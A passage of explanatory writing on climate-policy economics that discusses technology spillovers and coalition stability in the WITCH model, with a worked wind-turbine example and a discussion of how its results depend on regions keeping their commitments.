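Technology spillovers, as well as carbon, lead regions acting alone to do too little, because a region that invests pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2006), in *WITCH A World Induced Technical Change Hybrid Model*, include two such spillovers. One comes from learning by doing in technologies such as wind power, and the other from research on advanced biofuels, which lowers their cost in other regions too.

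Suppose that spending one billion dollars on wind turbines makes later turbines 300 million dollars cheaper in total, and that a region will build a tenth of those later turbines. The region counts only its own saving of 30 million dollars, so it sees a net cost of 970 million, while the net cost to the world is 700 million. It therefore builds too few turbines, for the same reason that it sets its carbon price too low. A carbon price that covered the whole world's damage would not close this gap, because the region would be paid for the carbon it avoids but not for the savings it creates elsewhere. Closing the gap takes a separate subsidy or an agreement on research.

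Shared technology also changes how outsiders respond to a coalition. In the game between North, South and East, outsiders emit more when others cut. In the 2011 WITCH study, however, Africa emits less outside the coalition than it would if nobody cooperated, because the coalition's investments make clean technology cheaper. It still emits more than it would as a member. Fuel prices have the opposite effect, because the oil price falls when a coalition burns less, and outsiders then burn more. Which effect is larger depends on how deep the coalition's cuts are and which regions stay out.

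Members of the WITCH coalitions cooperate only on carbon. Even when all twelve regions join, each ignores how its investments benefit the others. An agreement that also covered research would give its members more gains to share, but it might be no easier to sustain, because outsiders would get cheaper technology for free.

### Conclusions that depend on regions keeping their plans

The permit prices and the 1.7 degrees are the results that depend most on the assumption that no government loosens a cap for half a century, while the permit price rises above 2,000 dollars per ton of carbon and abatement costs the world up to 5.45 trillion dollars a year. Russia would have the clearest reason to break its pledge, since it gains from warming in this model. If firms and governments expected looser caps later, they would invest less in abatement now, and we could infer little about later permit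 prices from the early ones.

The finding that trading can raise emissions requires much weaker assumptions. It holds in any single year in which some regions have spare permits, as long as governments enforce that year's caps. The tax rule also balances costs within one year, so it doesn't require a commitment to future taxes. But the size of the tax depends on regions' expected future emissions, because the social cost of carbon adds up future damage.

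Transfers need commitment from both sides. In Eyckmans and Tulkens's scheme, China receives 1,304 billion dollars, and the regions that pay wait until after 2100 for most of their benefit. If China received all the money first, it could then stop cutting emissions. Yearly instalments would limit that risk, but the paying regions could also stop paying.

The 2011 WITCH study assumes that regions join at once and can never leave. This makes the coalitions of about 600 parts per million look more durable than they would be if members could reconsider, as they can in Zhu and colleagues' model. Irreversible membership matters less to the failure of the full coalition, because a region that prefers to stay out at the start probably wouldn't be more willing to join if it could leave later. That failure does depend on the assumption that the other eleven regions would continue without the one that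 stays out. Bosetti and colleagues point out that a large emitter might be more willing to take part if it expected its withdrawal to prevent any coalition from forming.
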